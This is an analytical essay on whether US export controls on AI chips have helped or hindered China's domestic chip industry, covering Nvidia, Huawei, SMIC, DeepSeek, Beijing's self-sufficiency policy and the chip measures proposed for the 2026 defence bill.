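
People who disagree about the controls are often answering different questions: whether Chinese companies want to switch, whether they can get enough Chinese chips, and whether they keep pace with US labs in the meantime. Suppose Chinese companies want *D* domestic accelerators in a year and Chinese suppliers can deliver *S*. The number they install is

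min(*D*, *S*).

A ban on Nvidia's products increases the number of Chinese chips in use when few companies want them, but mostly lengthens the wait for them when suppliers can't keep up. According to Hugging Face, hardly anyone took Huawei's and Cambricon's chips seriously before 2022. By September 2026, Huawei had admitted that it couldn't meet demand. A ban therefore helps Chinese chip makers less now than it did in 2023, when it helped them find customers, though high profits may pay for more factories later.

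### The case that controls helped Chinese chip makers

In an October 2025 article, Hugging Face argues that the 2022 controls sped up the growth of the industry they were meant to stall. Chinese labs no longer trusted their supply of Nvidia chips, so they put engineering time into Chinese chips and into models that needed less computation. Chinese chip makers gained demanding customers who helped them fix problems. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market began to fall from about 95%.

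The article's evidence supports only the claim in its summary, that controls "correlate" with faster Chinese production. According to the article, the controls arrived at almost the same time as ChatGPT, which made companies everywhere want more AI chips. That demand alone would have brought Chinese chip makers some customers.

The year after the first controls is more informative, because Nvidia kept selling China nearly its best products. CSIS explains that Nvidia could adapt quickly because it builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips to switch off faulty parts after manufacture. It turned the A100 into the A800, which had slower links between chips and was legal to export, by blowing the fuses that controlled those links. The H800 needed only minor redesign. US officials had assumed that a new chip for China would take years to develop.

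Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the 12 months to the end of October 2023, though some of that was for chips with little use in AI. Huawei's Ascend chips, on sale since 2018, spread widely only from 2024, after Washington had blocked exports of Nvidia's H800 to China. This fits the view that companies turned to Huawei only when they couldn't buy Nvidia's chips, but it isn't conclusive, because Chinese chips were also improving.

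Scarcity may also have made models more efficient. CSIS cites industry analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of DeepSeek's techniques are ideal for chips with slow links, such as the H800. That is good evidence that the controls influenced how DeepSeek designed its models, but the evidence that they sped up its progress is weaker. According to CSIS, DeepSeek's gains were in line with existing trends, and US labs with plenty of chips had already found some of the same techniques but not published them.

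Both companies associated with this view have something to gain. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, and Chinese ones are among the most popular on its site. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and the licence requirement for its H20 in April 2025 cost it $5.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, began arguing publicly that year that selling US chips worldwide was strategically important.

Huang's record on China is also a reason for caution. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* reports that Huang once said he was certain nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, while he was trying to build up the company's business there. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggling was taking place, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

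### The case that controls hold China back

Supporters of the controls may agree that the controls encourage Chinese firms to switch to Chinese chips. Rhodium Group's early 2025 analysis *Silent Saboteurs* describes faster Chinese self-reliance as a drawback that US policymakers had already accepted. They were betting that China would struggle to produce enough chips and that the US lead would grow in the meantime.

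The bet depends on the restrictions on lithography machines, memory and foreign foundries working together. For example, foundry rules make companies such as TSMC reluctant to accept Chinese designs, which sends more designers to SMIC's already crowded production lines. Events in 2026 fit this account fairly well, since demand for Huawei's chips exceeds supply.

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, supports the controls but thinks they can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts. For the controls to preserve a US lead, Washington would have to prevent large-scale smuggling and keep Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. Allen expected both to be extremely difficult.

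Export controls have only partly restricted maintenance of chipmaking equipment already in China. In 2022 the US government made the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam and KLA withdraw their service engineers from China's advanced production lines, but foreign competitors had to withdraw only staff with US passports. The Dutch and Japanese governments later restricted spare parts and upgrades, but as of early 2025 they still allowed servicing. Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report that SMIC had raised the yield on its Ascend line from 20% to 40% in a year, which doubles the number of working processors from each wafer without new machines.

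The Dutch and Japanese toolmakers argue that leaving China would backfire, because Chinese engineers trained on their equipment would take over the work and China would need foreign toolmakers even less. Nvidia's defenders make the same argument about chips, and the toolmakers also earn money from the business they are defending. The argument is less persuasive for chipmaking tools, because a company that loses access to Nvidia can at least order from Huawei, while nobody in China can yet replace the most advanced lithography machines.

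### Are Chinese labs keeping pace?

A large shortage of chips can produce a surprisingly short delay in model quality. CSIS quotes estimates by Epoch AI that better methods were multiplying what developers could do with a given amount of computation by about 3 each year, while the computation itself grew 4.6-fold. Together that is a factor of 13.8 a year. Suppose a Chinese lab has equally good methods but only 1/*g* of the leading lab's computing power, and that *g* stays the same. It reaches any given level later by

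ln *g* / ln 13.8 years.

By this formula, a fourfold shortage of computing power causes a delay of about six months, and a tenfold shortage about ten and a half months. CSIS judged that DeepSeek's models of January 2025 were broadly comparable to the best US models of mid-2024, a lag of about six months. So a small gap in quality doesn't show that the controls failed to restrict computing power. The formula is crude. Slower growth at the frontier would lengthen the delay, and learning from US models' answers would shorten it.

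The shortage may also grow. Rhodium Group reports that in early 2025 US officials expected the effects of their policy to appear as Nvidia's Blackwell chips spread through data centres outside China. If US labs' computing power grows 4.6-fold a year and a Chinese lab's only doubles, *g* rises by a factor of 2.3 each year. Moonshot's forecast that its release interval could double is consistent with a widening gap, although it concerns a complete loss of overseas computing.

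Keeping pace also requires enough chips to serve a model once it is trained. A lab can train an excellent model and still lack those chips, as DeepSeek did when it limited free use in November 2026.

### Beijing's policy as a competing cause

The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before the US export controls of October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and launched its "Made in China 2025" manufacturing plan a year later. Its 2017 AI strategy aimed for world-leading results in some areas by 2025. Huawei and Alibaba were both working on AI chips by 2018. China would therefore have had some kind of AI chip industry even without the controls.

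But US policy influenced some of this early effort. Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and restricted its access to foreign foundries in 2020, so Huawei had reason to look for Chinese suppliers well before the wider controls.

The push has since become more ambitious. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that his earlier worries about the lack of advanced domestic production had eased. CSIS reports that Ren described a network of more than 2,000 companies aiming for at least 70% self-sufficiency across the whole semiconductor supply chain by 2028. Huawei stands to benefit from government confidence in that plan, so the target is better evidence of intentions than of likely output.

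Beijing has also blocked purchases that Washington allowed. After the US government resumed H20 licences in 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly told companies to cancel Nvidia orders. The H200 is a clearer case. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that President Trump cleared it for approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million, but Beijing let in only a small share.

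Those orders suggest that after three years of controls, Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones, even when Nvidia had superseded the model on offer. Their own government held them back, though US policy may have influenced that decision too. Washington has approved, banned and reapproved Nvidia's products, which gives Beijing good reason not to let its AI industry depend on the latest approval.

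### What would separate the two causes?

Measuring the effect of US controls requires an estimate of what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls if Beijing's policy had stayed the same. Sales figures don't show this because Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes, so its sales mainly track production. Orders would be a better measure, but buyers inflate them when they expect rationing.

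A convincing study would need each company's monthly orders before and after each change in US rules. It would also need the dates of Chinese officials' private instructions, which Beijing often doesn't publish, and some measure of how good the Chinese alternatives were at the time. Hugging Face's timeline lists US and Chinese measures side by side but doesn't separate their effects.

When Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia, they don't need Beijing's permission to import them, and they have mostly rented Nvidia chips. This suggests that the switch to Chinese chips at home is due more to US and Chinese government policy than to the appeal of the hardware. But Huawei has had few chips to spare for export, so companies renting abroad may not have had much choice.

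### The chip measures in the defence bill

Congress is now close to tightening the controls through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Lawmakers like to attach other measures to the NDAA because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

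Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, covers three measures that lawmakers moved to add in July:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got it into the Senate version, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports.
- **The Chip Security Act** is aimed at smuggling. As introduced in 2025, it would require a way to verify where controlled chips are.
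- **The MATCH Act** concerns chip-making equipment and is meant to bring allies' controls into line with those of the United States.

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them to the defense bill, and that leaders could release the final package within days. The measures were not yet law.

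The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) quotes lawmakers and advocates who thought Congress was more likely to tighten export controls after reports that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent.

Supporters of the measures expect China to keep exploiting any gap that Congress leaves open. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse the US government of knowingly protecting such loopholes while claiming to want to win the AI race. Among opponents, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) warns of harm to the US chip industry in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. Nvidia and AMD, which would lose potential sales, lobbied the White House to remove or soften the provisions,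 according to Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Beijing calls the measures a threat to global supply chains.

People arguing over the Blackwell ban overstate how much it would change. The US government already bars sales of the B300, and the H200 would remain available case by case. The ban would mainly prevent a president, for 18 months, from relaxing the policy. That would reassure Huawei and companies designing their own chips that Nvidia's best products won't suddenly return to the market, so the critics may be right that a ban protects Chinese suppliers.

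The equipment measure could matter more, because production now limits the switch to Chinese chips. If the Netherlands and Japan stopped servicing machines in China, SMIC would find it harder to maintain its output and improve its yields. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers predict that Chinese engineers would take over the work. They might in time, but they may not be ready to repair production lines that break down in 2027.
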